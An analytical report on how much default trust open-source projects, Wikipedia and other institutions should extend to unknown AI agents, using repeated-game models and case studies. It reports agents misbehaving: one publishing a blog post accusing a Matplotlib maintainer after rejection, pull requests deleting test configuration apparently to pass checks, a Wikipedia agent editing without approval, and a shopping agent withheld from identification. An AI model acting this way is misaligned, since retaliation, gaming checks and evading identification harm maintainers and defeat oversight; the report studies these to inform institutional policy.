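# How Much Default Cooperation Human Institutions Should Extend to AI Agents

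## The problem and the repeated game used to study it

An AI agent is a language model with tools and instructions that takes actions for someone, often without a person approving each one. Agents now submit code to software projects, edit encyclopedias, trade in marketplaces and send requests to public offices. The people who deal with these agents often cannot tell who set one up or how closely anyone is watching it, but they still have to decide how to treat it. In this report, an institution is any community or body with rules about whom it deals with, from a volunteer software project to a court. An institution's default cooperation is how well it treats an agent it has no record of. The question here is how much default cooperation institutions should extend.

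Economists and biologists have long studied a simpler form of the question: when does someone benefit from helping a stranger who may take advantage of it, if the two might meet again? Their standard tool is a small repeated game, which leaves out much of what makes AI agents difficult but gives exact conditions under which cooperation can last.

### A code change from an agent nobody knows

Matplotlib is a popular Python library for drawing charts that depends on volunteers. In February 2026, an account whose owner was unknown opened a pull request there, a proposed code change that a maintainer reviews and then merges or rejects. The change was meant to make the library slightly faster and addressed an issue labeled "Good first issue". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the pull request was clearly AI-generated, and the account appeared to run on OpenClaw, a program for running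 AI agents. When a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, closed the pull request, the agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice.

Shambaugh explains the refusal in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The project required a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on its volunteers. He had also written up the issue to teach beginners, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. In later discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed-up was too fragile to merge, whoever submitted it.

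Such a case involves two parties besides the institution and the agent. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent; nobody had come forward as this one's operator when Shambaugh wrote. The developer is the company that trained the model the agent runs on.

The project cooperates by reading the submission properly and answering it. Other institutions may cooperate by granting access to a system, trading on fair terms or dealing with a query. The agent cooperates by sending work that someone has checked, being honest about where it came from, and accepting a refusal. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) defines cooperation similarly for commerce. A virtual sales agent cooperates by selling products that match what the customer asked for and defects by pushing more expensive ones, while the customer cooperates by continuing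 to use it.

Such requests are now common overall, but many repositories receive few of them. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), a tracker of public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, found an agent's mark on 21% of sampled pull requests up to the end of October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), the median repository in one dataset saw one or two agent pull requests in three months. In 78.9% of cases, a single developer read the agent's code, fixed it and merged it, and often that developer had also prompted the agent. So a large share of agent submissions probably comes from people the project already knows, and strangers probably send fewer than the totals suggest.

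### The donation game

LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, describe the game as follows. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs the giver c and brings the other side b, with b larger than c. Defecting costs nothing and brings the other side nothing. With b = 2 and c = 1 the payoffs are these, the institution's first in each pair:

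| | Agent's side cooperates | Agent's side defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Institution cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Institution defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the two sides meet only once. If the agent's side cooperates, the institution gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If the agent's side defects, the institution gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Either way, the institution gets 1 more by defecting, because it saves the cost c. The agent's side faces the same payoffs. Both therefore defect and get 0, although both could have had 1. This makes the donation game a prisoner's dilemma, which is any game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

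Repeating the game can change the result. Let δ, the continuation probability, be the chance that the same two parties meet again and recognise each other. The simplest rule for repeated play is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at the first meeting and then copies the other side's previous move. Han and colleagues note that tit-for-tat won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held for strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

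Against a tit-for-tat player, a single defection saves c today. It forfeits b at the next meeting, because the other player answers in kind, and that meeting takes place with probability δ. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when

δb ≥ c.

With b = 2 and c = 1, δ must be at least 0.5. The threshold is the same for a player considering permanent defection. The expected number of meetings, including the first, is 1/(1 − δ), so steady cooperation earns an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − δ). Permanent defection earns b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation earns at least as much as defection when (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which again gives δb ≥ c. At δ = 0.9, the parties can expect ten meetings, and cooperation earns 10 while defection earns 2. At δ = 0.5, both earn 2. At δ = 0.2, cooperation earns 1.25 and defection still earns 2.

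The same condition appears throughout this literature. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, state it as δ > c/b, which differs only in excluding the case where δ equals c/b. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) reaches the same threshold for large populations whose members switch strategies according to what those strategies earn. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, use the payoffs in the table above and let a fixed share of players leave after each period. When players cannot change their names, full cooperation can last in their model if no more than half leave each period. At least half must therefore stay, which matches the threshold of one half for these payoffs.

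Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players always defect, neither has a reason to stop, whatever δ is. Pal and colleagues also simulated populations in which players respond only to how the other player has treated them and tend to copy what succeeds. These populations mostly defected at δ = 0.5 and mostly cooperated at δ = 0.99. An institution that expects to deal with an agent once is therefore in a very different position from one that will deal with it every week.

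### Noise, reputation and identity

So far each player has known exactly what the other did and with whom it was dealing. Institutions often know neither.

Noise means errors that make a well-meant act turn out badly or look bad, and records of agents' work contain plenty of it. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 of 9,799 human-reviewed agent pull requests to find the reasons for each decision. Clear failure by the agent explained only 35.7% of the rejections. Another 31.2% came from constraints in the project's workflow, and 33.1% showed no visible reason. Counting every rejection as a bad act by the agent would therefore be wrong or unverifiable in nearly two-thirds of cases. Tit-for-tat handles such errors poorly because one mistaken defection can set two well-meaning players retaliating in turn, so choosing a strategy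 also means choosing how often to forgive.

Reputation is a record of past conduct that others can consult before dealing with someone. Friedman and Resnick distinguish it from repetition, which makes people behave well because they fear the consequences at their next meeting with the same party. Reputation extends those consequences to meetings with everyone else. In Pal and colleagues' model, reputation can sustain cooperation even between parties who seldom meet twice, provided that observers are rarely wrong about what they see.

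Something like a track record already seems to matter in software projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes for performance problems that coding agents had submitted. Projects accepted 37% of them when they had never seen the agent before, 31% when they had seen it but merged none of its earlier pull requests, 51% when they had merged one to four, and 70% when they had merged twenty or more. "Agent" here means a product, such as Codex or Devin, rather than one operator's copy of it. Another possible explanation for the pattern is that projects with many merged agent changes are the ones whose own members use the product. The gap between agents and humans is harder to explain this way. Earlier work reviewed in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, less often than human pull requests by the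 same people in the same projects.

Repetition and reputation both depend on agents keeping the same identity, which is why the definition of δ above includes recognition. A cheap identity is a name or account that its holder can easily drop and replace. On the internet, according to Friedman and Resnick, this may take just a few keystrokes. An agent that defects and returns under a new name each time can exploit an institution that plays tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat cooperates with every newcomer. The agent gains 2 at each meeting and the institution loses 1. Institutions can defend themselves by treating all newcomers worse, but this also hurts the honest ones.

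### What is different about AI agents

People with disposable accounts troubled online communities long before language models did. AI agents add other difficulties. One is that a careless operator's agent can look the same from outside as an adversarial operator's. A careless operator means no harm but supervises the agent too poorly to prevent it, while an adversarial operator uses the agent to exploit or damage the institution. Shambaugh could think of two explanations for the blog post. Someone might have told the agent to retaliate, either directly or in the file of standing instructions that OpenClaw calls its "soul" document. Or the agent, which can edit that file itself, might have written the post without such an order. He considered the difference between bad actors and poor supervision "a distinction with little difference", which is fair from the target's point of view. The difference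 may matter more to an institution choosing a sanction, since a careless operator might respond to a warning that an adversarial one would ignore.

The number of agents one person can run is another difficulty. Shambaugh points out that one person with a hundred agents can harass thousands of people, where a single bad actor could once harm only a few. Ordinary submissions cause a milder version of the problem, because agents have sped up writing patches much more than reviewing them. Schmalbach reports in *GitHub Is Capping the AI Pull Request Flood* that developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month, though AI does not account for all of the rise. GitHub now lets each project limit how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once, and pull requests that an agent opens count towards the limit.

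Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, observe that an operator can abandon an agent after misconduct and replace it at low cost, with few consequences for whoever controls it. An agent can also change while keeping the same name. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, describe an agent as an assembly of a model, standing instructions, tools and memory. An operator can swap any of these and alter the agent's behaviour without changing the account. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation cannot work for such agents at all. In Gatta and colleagues' model, reputation can still discipline an agent if returning is expensive and a good reputation takes a long time to rebuild.

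### Where the game fits badly

Friedman and Resnick concede that some of the dealings they discuss, such as health support forums, are not pure prisoner's dilemmas, but they defend the game because it shows the incentives starkly. The game also differs in several ways from dealings between institutions and AI agents, and some of these differences affect the results.

First, the stakes are unequal in practice. In the table, both sides give up 1 and receive 2, but a volunteer may spend an evening reviewing a change that took the agent's operator a few minutes. Each side therefore has its own version of the condition, based on its own cost and benefit. Suppose proper supervision has a cost of 1 per submission for the operator, who gains 1.25 from a merged change. Good conduct is then worthwhile for the operator only if δ is at least 0.8. For a project that gives up 1 to review a change and gains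 4 from a sound one, δ needs to be only 0.25. If δ falls, the project could remain willing to cooperate long after the operator no longer has a reason to.

The institution's payoff of 2 is also doubtful, because it requires the institution to take the other side's help and give nothing back, like a buyer who keeps the goods without paying. But a project that closes a sound pull request unread usually loses the change too, even though it saves the reviewing time.

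The players in the game move simultaneously, but an institution normally moves first and in public. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, for example, now bars bots and agents from opening issues or pull requests and from commenting. It makes human contributors responsible for what they produce with AI, and it cites the project's limited developer time. Any operator can read such a policy beforehand and choose the conduct that benefits them most under it. The same policy must also cover every unknown agent, because the institution has no record to tell them apart.

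A tit-for-tat player needs to know what the other side did last time, and most models assume that finding out takes no effort. Han and colleagues instead subtract something from the player's payoff for checking, and argue that this deduction is larger with AI agents because their workings are harder to see. In a software project, the volunteers are short of time for the review that would show whether a submission was made in good faith.

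Finally, some harms cannot be undone, whereas in the game one round of mutual cooperation makes up for a loss of 1. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the affair and attributed quotations to him that it later admitted AI had fabricated. It took the article down, but people had already read it. Later good behaviour by the agent would not have repaired any of this.

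### The decisions in order

An institution that deals with unknown agents must make a series of choices. They arise in roughly the order below, because most depend on earlier ones.

1. How much it could gain from a first act of trust, and how much it could lose.
2. Which agents to admit, to what, and by what rule.
3. Whose record to consult: the agent's, the operator's or the developer's.
4. What to ask of newcomers when a banned agent can return under another name. The main candidates are dues, meaning a period of worse treatment, and a bond, meaning a deposit that the newcomer forfeits after misconduct.
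5. How often to go back to cooperating after a bad act.
6. How to tell a careless operator from an adversarial one, and how far the response to each should differ.
7. How much weight to give a good record, including one that other institutions have compiled, and how much checking to drop because of it.
8. How to find out whether agents and their operators change their conduct in response to the policy.

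## Estimating what a first act of trust gains and risks

To decide how to treat unknown agents, an institution first needs a rough idea of what it gains by trusting a good one and what it loses by trusting a bad one. It can then easily calculate what share of agents must be good for the expected gains from trust to exceed the expected losses. Estimating the numbers is harder, because the actual share of good agents differs between institutions, can change within months, and depends partly on how welcoming the institution is.

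### The break-even rule

Suppose the institution meets each agent once and either trusts it or refuses it. Refusal leaves the institution where it was. Trust brings a gain G if the agent is good and a loss L if it is bad. If p is the share of good agents among those that turn up, trust brings pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when

p > L/(G + L).

If a bad agent does as much harm as a good agent does good, an institution gains on average from trusting new agents only if more than half of them are good. The share must exceed 90% if the harm is nine times as large as the benefit.

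In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) reach the same condition for people deciding whether to adopt an AI product. In their model, a user gains b from a safe product and gets μb from an unsafe one. If the unsafe product does harm, μ is negative and the user's loss is −μb. When a share α of developers make safe products, always adopting beats never adopting if αb + (1 − α)μb > 0.

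The donation game gives the same result if an institution that refuses gets nothing, rather than keeping the other side's help for free. An institution that trusts then gains b − c if the other side cooperates and loses c if it doesn't. Trust is therefore worthwhile on average only if p exceeds c/b, the same fraction that the continuation probability had to reach.

### Careless and adversarial losses

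An agent run by a careless operator usually wastes some time, but one run by an adversarial operator can do serious damage. Averaging the two into a single L hides how much of it comes from adversarial operators, even though they are rarer.

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. A sound submission is worth 3 hours of work to a project, after subtracting the time to review it. A careless one costs 1 hour. An adversarial one costs 60 hours, because the project has to find the damage, undo it and warn its users. Let 60% of submissions be sound and a share a be adversarial, so that the remaining 0.4 − a are careless. The average result of trusting, in hours per submission, is

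0.6 × 3 − (0.4 − a) × 1 − a × 60 = 1.4 − 59a.

Trust saves time overall only when a is below about 2.4%. At 5%, the project loses an average of about an hour and a half per accepted submission, even though most of them are sound.

Now suppose the project limits what a new agent's work can touch, and this cuts the worst loss to 6 hours. The average becomes 1.4 − 5a, and the project can tolerate an adversarial share of up to 28%. Getting better submissions from everyone else helps far less:

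| Situation | Adversarial share the project can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 60% sound, worst loss 60 hours | 2.4% |
| 80% sound, worst loss 60 hours | 3.7% |
| No careless submissions at all, worst loss 60 hours | 4.8% |
| 60% sound, worst loss 6 hours | 28% |

Limiting the stake can matter more than judging the agent. If the project tried to spot adversarial agents instead, it would have to catch nine in ten of them without rejecting a single sound submission to do as well as it does with the lower stake.

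It also makes the project less dependent on the adversarial share, which it can hardly know. To be 95% confident that this share is below 2.4%, a project would need to see about 125 submissions in a row without an adversarial one, and be sure that it would recognise one. To be equally confident that the share is below 28%, it would need to see only ten.

Limiting an agent's permissions may also make it less useful. If the limits reduced the value of a sound submission from 3 hours to 2, the tolerable share would fall from 28% to 16%, which is still nearly seven times the original figure.

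### Keeping the first stake small

Pull requests already limit what a project risks somewhat, because nothing in the project changes until a maintainer merges one. The largest losses tend to come from people who can do more than submit pull requests. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points to the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, two attacks that spread through widely used software after malicious releases from developer accounts that others already trusted. Chiang concludes that restricting who may submit addresses the volume of submissions but not the problem of trust, and that projects lack reviewers and proper control of permissions.

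Even a stranger's pull request can change parts of a project that it shouldn't. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined submissions that maintainers had labelled "slop", meaning low-value generated work. One edited the project's automated workflow, and another removed the configuration of the project's automated tests, apparently to make the change pass. A project can guard against this by requiring a maintainer's approval before anyone changes the checks, and by running a newcomer's code without access to passwords or publishing rights. Similarly, a marketplace can keep a new agent's orders small, and a public office can let an agent file requests but not alter records.

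An institution also risks its reviewers' time, but it can limit how much. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, now allow each contributor only two open pull requests at once. According to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026), they wanted each change done properly before its author sent more. The cap applies whether or not the contributor uses AI, so the maintainers do not have to work out who does.

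Permissions can't limit every loss. In the Matplotlib case, the agent published its attack on its own blog after Shambaugh refused the submission, so tighter access to the project would have changed nothing. The case also contradicts the break-even rule's assumption that refusal leads to no loss.

### What a first meeting is worth later

The rule so far treats each meeting as the only one. If the institution will deal with the same agent again, a first act of trust also gives the institution information about the agent, which it can use to stop cooperating before losses accumulate.

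Suppose a good agent gains an institution 3 hours at each meeting and a bad one loses it 6. In a single meeting, trust is worthwhile on average only if more than two-thirds of agents are good. If there are ten meetings and the institution stops after the first bad act, a good agent gains it 30 hours in total and a bad one still loses it only 6, so trust is worthwhile when more than one-sixth of agents are good. An institution that refuses every newcomer forgoes this gain and never finds out whether it underestimated the share of good agents.

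Bashir and colleagues also count the time a user spends checking. In their model, a user who checks the product every time and stops after a bad result bears the loss from a bad agent once in r rounds, whereas a user who always adopts bears it in every round. But the careful user has to spend time on each check. If a check takes an hour in the example above, the share of good agents has to exceed 44% rather than one-sixth. Checking can still be much better than blind trust. If 60% of agents are good, it is the better policy as long as each check takes less than about 2.2 hours.

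All of this depends on recognising the agent when it returns. If bad agents come back under new names and make up the same share of each round's arrivals, the threshold goes back to two-thirds.

The institution also has to look at how the work turned out, because its own decision to accept the work is weak evidence that the work was good. *Merged, Not Measured* ran 30 performance fixes that projects had merged from coding agents. Only 18 delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, while three delivered less and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the software behaved on inputs that the tests did not cover. A project that counted all 30 merges as good first meetings would have been wrong about many of them.

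A small test is most informative about agents that behave the same way whatever the stakes. Carelessness probably shows early, because a careless operator has no reason to supervise the first submission better than the tenth. But an adversarial operator can send sound work until the institution offers something worth stealing. The institution should therefore raise the stakes slowly, even when the first results are good.

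### How many agents submit work, and how good it is

The highest estimate of agent work comes from GitHub, which counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. Outside trackers rely on visible marks, such as a line naming an agent as co-author, so they probably miss many pull requests that agents worked on. aiworld.eu's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) searched a million repositories and found agents as co-authors on 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. Amplifying found such marks on 32.5% of the pull requests it had sampled up to 27 September 2026. The samples and dates differ, so these shares are only rough guides.

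Relatively few pull requests from AI agents go to established projects. The research dataset AIDev holds 2.7 million, but *Merged, Not Measured* counts only 71,677 of them in repositories with more than 100 stars, which are GitHub's version of bookmarks.

Researchers usually judge the quality of agents' work by how often projects accept it, and the rates vary widely. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average acceptance rates of 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Claude has the highest rate, even though people mainly used it in larger and more complex repositories. An institution can't use one of these rates directly as its p, because the rates include agents run by a project's own members and depend on whether anyone had time to review the work. *Where Do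 AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examines more than 33,000 agent pull requests and finds that the most common pattern among unmerged ones was abandonment by reviewers, with little or no human response.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring strangers' contributions. It compares 294 popular projects' activity in 2025 with a forecast based on 2023 and 2024. It excludes accounts marked as bots, so the figures cover people's accounts, whether or not AI wrote the code. Projects received 6.8% more pull requests than forecast, or about 520 more a week across the sample. Nearly all of the increase came from repeat contributors, while the drop in quality was concentrated among one-time contributors. Projects merged a share of one-time contributors' pull requests that was 18% below forecast, or about nine percentage points, compared with 3.5%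 below forecast for repeat contributors.

Afroz and colleagues found no such break when they applied the same method as if the change had come in January 2024, which makes a statistical accident less likely. But the method can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in 2025, and the analysis doesn't cover the much larger volumes of 2026.

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests up to July 2026 whose title or label contained "slop" or a similar term. After they removed false matches by hand, 1,786 pull requests in 76 repositories remained. The monthly count never exceeded five before September 2025 and peaked at 342 in May 2026. Projects merged 11 of the 1,786, or 0.6%. That figure describes work that maintainers had already judged bad, so it is not an acceptance rate for agents in general. The total is a lower bound, because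 most maintainers who close a bad submission never label it this way. Part of the rise may reflect the growing popularity of the word.

The burden falls unevenly across projects. Two repositories received 42% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found, while half of the affected repositories received four or fewer. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey, which also found that large projects suffer most and that their maintainers now name burnout as their main concern. A small project that used a large project's estimates would probably be too suspicious of AI agents.

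There is much less evidence on adversarial submissions. In Raskin and colleagues' data, maintainers said they suspected malicious code in only three cases, which is under 0.2% and far below the 2.4% in the example. But maintainers gave no reason for hundreds of the pull requests, and a competent attacker would try to send work that nobody flags. Most institutions will still have to guess the adversarial share, which is another reason to keep the worst loss small.

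### How the default changes the mix

An accurate estimate of p can also become wrong soon after an institution sets its policy, because the policy affects who turns up.

Suppose someone who wants a merged change for their CV considers it worth 5 hours of effort. If writing the change takes 2 hours, sending it is worthwhile only when projects accept at least 40% of such changes. If an agent does the work and the sender spends one minute, one acceptance in 300 is enough. Even the 0.6% acceptance rate among flagged submissions would make sending worthwhile.

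Maintainers believe that people are submitting AI-generated contributions to improve their CVs. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes contributions as a kind of currency because recruiters look at them. Someone can now ask Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them and submit the fixes, without ever having used the software. Practitioners gave the same explanation in comments that Afroz and colleagues collected. None of this shows what share of senders have that motive.

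A generous default makes acceptance more likely and so draws more of these submissions. In the earlier example, leaving out adversarial agents, a project that receives ten submissions a week, six of them sound, gains 14 hours a week. If its reputation for reading everything attracts another 20 careless submissions a week and no more sound ones, it instead loses 6 hours a week, because the sound share falls from 60% to 20%, below the 25% needed to break even. Once reviewers have no time to spare, a careless submission may also displace a sound one, which raises the loss from 1 hour to 4. A fee or deposit would make bad submissions less attractive, while a stricter admission rule would also turn away some good newcomers.

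Experience at curl only partly fits this reasoning. The project used to pay for reports of security flaws. According to Afroz and colleagues, AI-generated reports reduced the share of valid reports from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, ended the payments on 1 February 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he reports that the AI slop had gone by April and that 15–16% of reports were again confirmed vulnerabilities. Yet reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which one would not expect after payments ended. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the better quality mainly to better tools. The policy may also have helped, but nobody can tell by how much.

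The break-even rule shows what the change in quality was worth. A good report must bring more than L(1 − p)/p. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says a report takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's time. If 5% of reports are valid, a valid one must be worth at least 38 to 152 hours, but at 15% the threshold falls to 11 to 45 hours. A serious flaw in software as widely used as curl could easily be worth that. Reports that don't identify vulnerabilities can also be useful. Anthropic's scanner returned 45 findings when curl had it search its code. By Stenberg's newsletter of November 14, 2026, the team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs.

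Even so, the team could not keep up. In September 2025 curl received three or four reports a week, and *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) said that assessing one took from hours to several days and usually several people. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) put the rate at more than one a day by May 2026, and for some days in October there were about ten a day. Reports may be worth reading on average and still take more hours than the team has. The team kept accepting reports but reduced the work of handling them. Since more than 90% quickly prove to be below high severity, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that these would go to the public tracker, where anyone can help assess them.

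## Choosing a rule for admitting agents

Once an institution has a rough idea of what it could gain and lose by trusting unknown agents, it needs an admission rule that operators can read and follow. The rules now in use fall into five broad types.

| Rule | What it asks for | Whom it wrongly keeps out | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all | Acceptable work | Nobody by design, but good work can get lost in a long queue | None needed |
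| Open with disclosure | A statement of what AI did | People who forget, or who don't know what counts | Saying nothing |
| Responsible human | A person who has checked the work and answers for it | Reliable agents that work unattended | Letting the agent answer reviewers' questions |
| Sponsorship | Approval from someone the institution trusts | Capable strangers without contacts | Borrowing or buying an approved account |
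| Closed | No agents | Every good agent | Posting the agent's work under a person's name |

In the software example from the previous section, turning away a sound submission loses the project 3 hours, and turning away a careless one saves it 1 hour. A rule therefore saves time only if it turns away more than three careless submissions for every sound one. An adversarial submission that would waste 60 hours cancels out the gain from 20 sound ones.

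### Open to all, or open with disclosure

Open-source projects have usually invited anyone to report security flaws. A popular project used to get two or three reports a week, according to Axios, and some now get hundreds at once. An open rule works only if enough operators send sound work and the institution has time to find it among the rest. An institution can run out of time to sort submissions even when enough of them are sound, as curl did.

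An institution can stay open to agents and still punish bad conduct. In February 2026, contributors to NuttX, an operating system for small devices, began voting on whether to copy Matplotlib's AI policy. One contributor suggested softer wording that would warn that automated contributions can be of low value and that people who post such contributions may be banned, while "keeping the path open for good use". This wording would save maintainers less time than a ban on agents, because they have to read a submission before they can tell that it is bad.

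Under disclosure rules, operators supply information that reviewers can't easily get themselves. NumPy's *AI Policy* requires contributors to the numerical computing library to name the AI tools they used, explain how they used them and specify which code or text is AI-generated. The project rejects any pull request without this disclosure. NatCap's *AI Policy*, which covers a registry of community plugins, calls only for a ticked box and states that disclosing AI use will not count against the plugin.

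That promise gives operators a reason to be honest. Suppose a project accepts 60% of agent work when it doesn't know an agent was involved, but only 40% when the operator discloses it. Suppose it also detects undisclosed agent work with probability d and rejects what it detects. An operator who discloses has a 40% chance of acceptance, compared with 60% × (1 − d) for one who doesn't, so disclosure improves the odds only if d is above one-third. If the project judges disclosed and undisclosed work by the same standard, any chance of detection makes disclosure the better choice.

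Banning people who conceal AI use would also encourage honesty, but less so if they can return under another name. A project that wants to know which submissions come from agents should probably not reject them for coming from agents.

### A human who answers for the work

Many software projects let contributors use AI but hold a person responsible for the result. The *AI Policy* of webpack, a tool for packaging JavaScript code, allows contributors to use any AI tool, but they must read and review everything a model generated before asking anyone else to. They should also be able to answer questions about it.

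NumPy is stricter. Contributors must understand both their change and the existing code around it. They may not use AI to write pull request descriptions or to talk to the developers, except for translation and grammar. Agents may not submit pull requests autonomously.

Matplotlib goes further still. It bars agents from contacting the project directly and also tells people not to use AI for problems they couldn't solve without it. Its pull request template asks whether and how the contributor used AI. Maintainers may ban people whose irresponsible use of AI harms the project, or report them to GitHub.

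All these rules assume that the submitter will spend time on each submission, and they move the first check from the volunteers to the submitter. This changes who finds it worthwhile to submit. In the earlier example, someone who valued a merged change at 5 hours of effort needed only one acceptance in 300 submissions. If they must spend an hour reading and understanding each change, they need at least one in five.

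But the rule only puts that burden on senders who follow it. Reviewers mostly see text, and an agent can write a convincing answer to a reviewer's question. Questions still catch some people. Robinson, of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that many people who send security reports now lack the basic knowledge to help with follow-up questions. Asking takes up maintainers' time, though, and the rule was supposed to save that time.

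The rule also keeps out some good work. In its guide, Matplotlib welcomes specialists in other fields who don't regularly use the library. If an oceanographer noticed that a type of map was drawn wrongly but couldn't fix the code, they could report the problem under the guide but not submit an agent's fix, even a correct one. The rule also excludes operators who test an agent thoroughly but don't read each change. Excluding them will keep out more good work as agents get more reliable.

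### Sponsorship by a trusted member

Some projects require contributors to get approval before anyone looks at their work. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone who isn't on its list of vouched users. Its maintainers say AI has made plausible but poor contributions so easy to generate that they can no longer trust people by default. Even people who contributed before the system began have to apply. Users who repeatedly break the rules or send poor work go on a public list of denounced users.

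Mitchell Hashimoto, Ghostty's creator, released the system as a tool called Vouch that other projects can use. Each project decides who may vouch and what an unvouched person can do. Projects can also combine their lists, according to the It's FOSS article *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*.

Sponsorship deals better with cheap identities than an ordinary ban does, because a new name is worthless until someone vouches for it.

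Requiring approval first mainly burdens people who want to contribute once, since someone who has found a small bug may not think it worth asking. These are also the contributors whose work got worse in 2025, according to Afroz and colleagues. Their figures imply that projects merged about 41% of one-time contributors' pull requests, against a forecast of about 50%. In the software example without adversarial agents, a project breaks even when 25% of submissions are sound. If merging is even a rough guide to soundness, one-time contributions were still worth reading on average. But the figures come from people's accounts in 2025, so they are weak evidence about agents acting alone in late 2026.

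Sponsorship assumes that members can judge outsiders, and that trust in a person extends to whatever that person later connects to the account. A sponsored contributor could hand the account to an unsupervised agent the next day. Members may also vouch too freely if a bad recommendation has no consequences for them. A project could suspend the member's right to vouch in such cases, but members might then sponsor only people they already know.

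### Closed to agents

The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches programming and data skills, doesn't allow any contributions from agents because, according to its *Generative AI Contributions Policy*, they are a significant security risk and no human is involved after the initial prompt. The organisation exempts its own automated workflows. If a maintainer thinks a contribution breaks the policy, the recommended response is a standard message asking for changes, clarification or human review. This gives anyone wrongly suspected a chance to explain.

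Wikipedia requires permission to run a bot and tightly limits AI-written text. In March 2026, its editors replaced a guideline that had only prohibited using AI to generate new articles from scratch with a stricter one. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains that editors may still use a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. The change passed by 40 votes to 2, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, worried about agents as well as people, because an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

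An agent called TomWikiAssist had tested the older approval rule that same month. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* identifies its operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. The agent wrote articles on subjects such as Constitutional AI, a method for training language models, and disclosed on its user page that it used AI. Volunteers accepted some of its changes before one of them flagged an article as probably written by a language model. When editors asked, the agent admitted that it had not applied for approval, and an administrator blocked it. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* reports that the agent had been told to edit Wikipedia, according to its blog, but chose the articles itself, and that no human approved the changes.

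The administrator could block the account without checking whether its edits were accurate, which saves a lot of work. The agent maintained that they were accurate, and if it was right, Wikipedia lost good edits.

A closed rule is hard to enforce against people who hide what they are doing. TomWikiAssist declared its use of AI and answered questions about its status. An operator who pasted the same text into Wikipedia from an ordinary account would have been harder to catch, and Beutler Ink notes that some observers doubt whether editors can enforce the new guideline at all. A ban most reliably removes agents whose operators are open about them. These operators are probably more careful than average, so the agents that remain could be worse than the ones removed.

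### Amazon, Perplexity and Shopify

A lawsuit over shopping agents centres on the same problem. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can log into a user's Amazon account and buy things. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) argued that shopping agents must operate transparently so that a site can monitor them and restrict harmful conduct.

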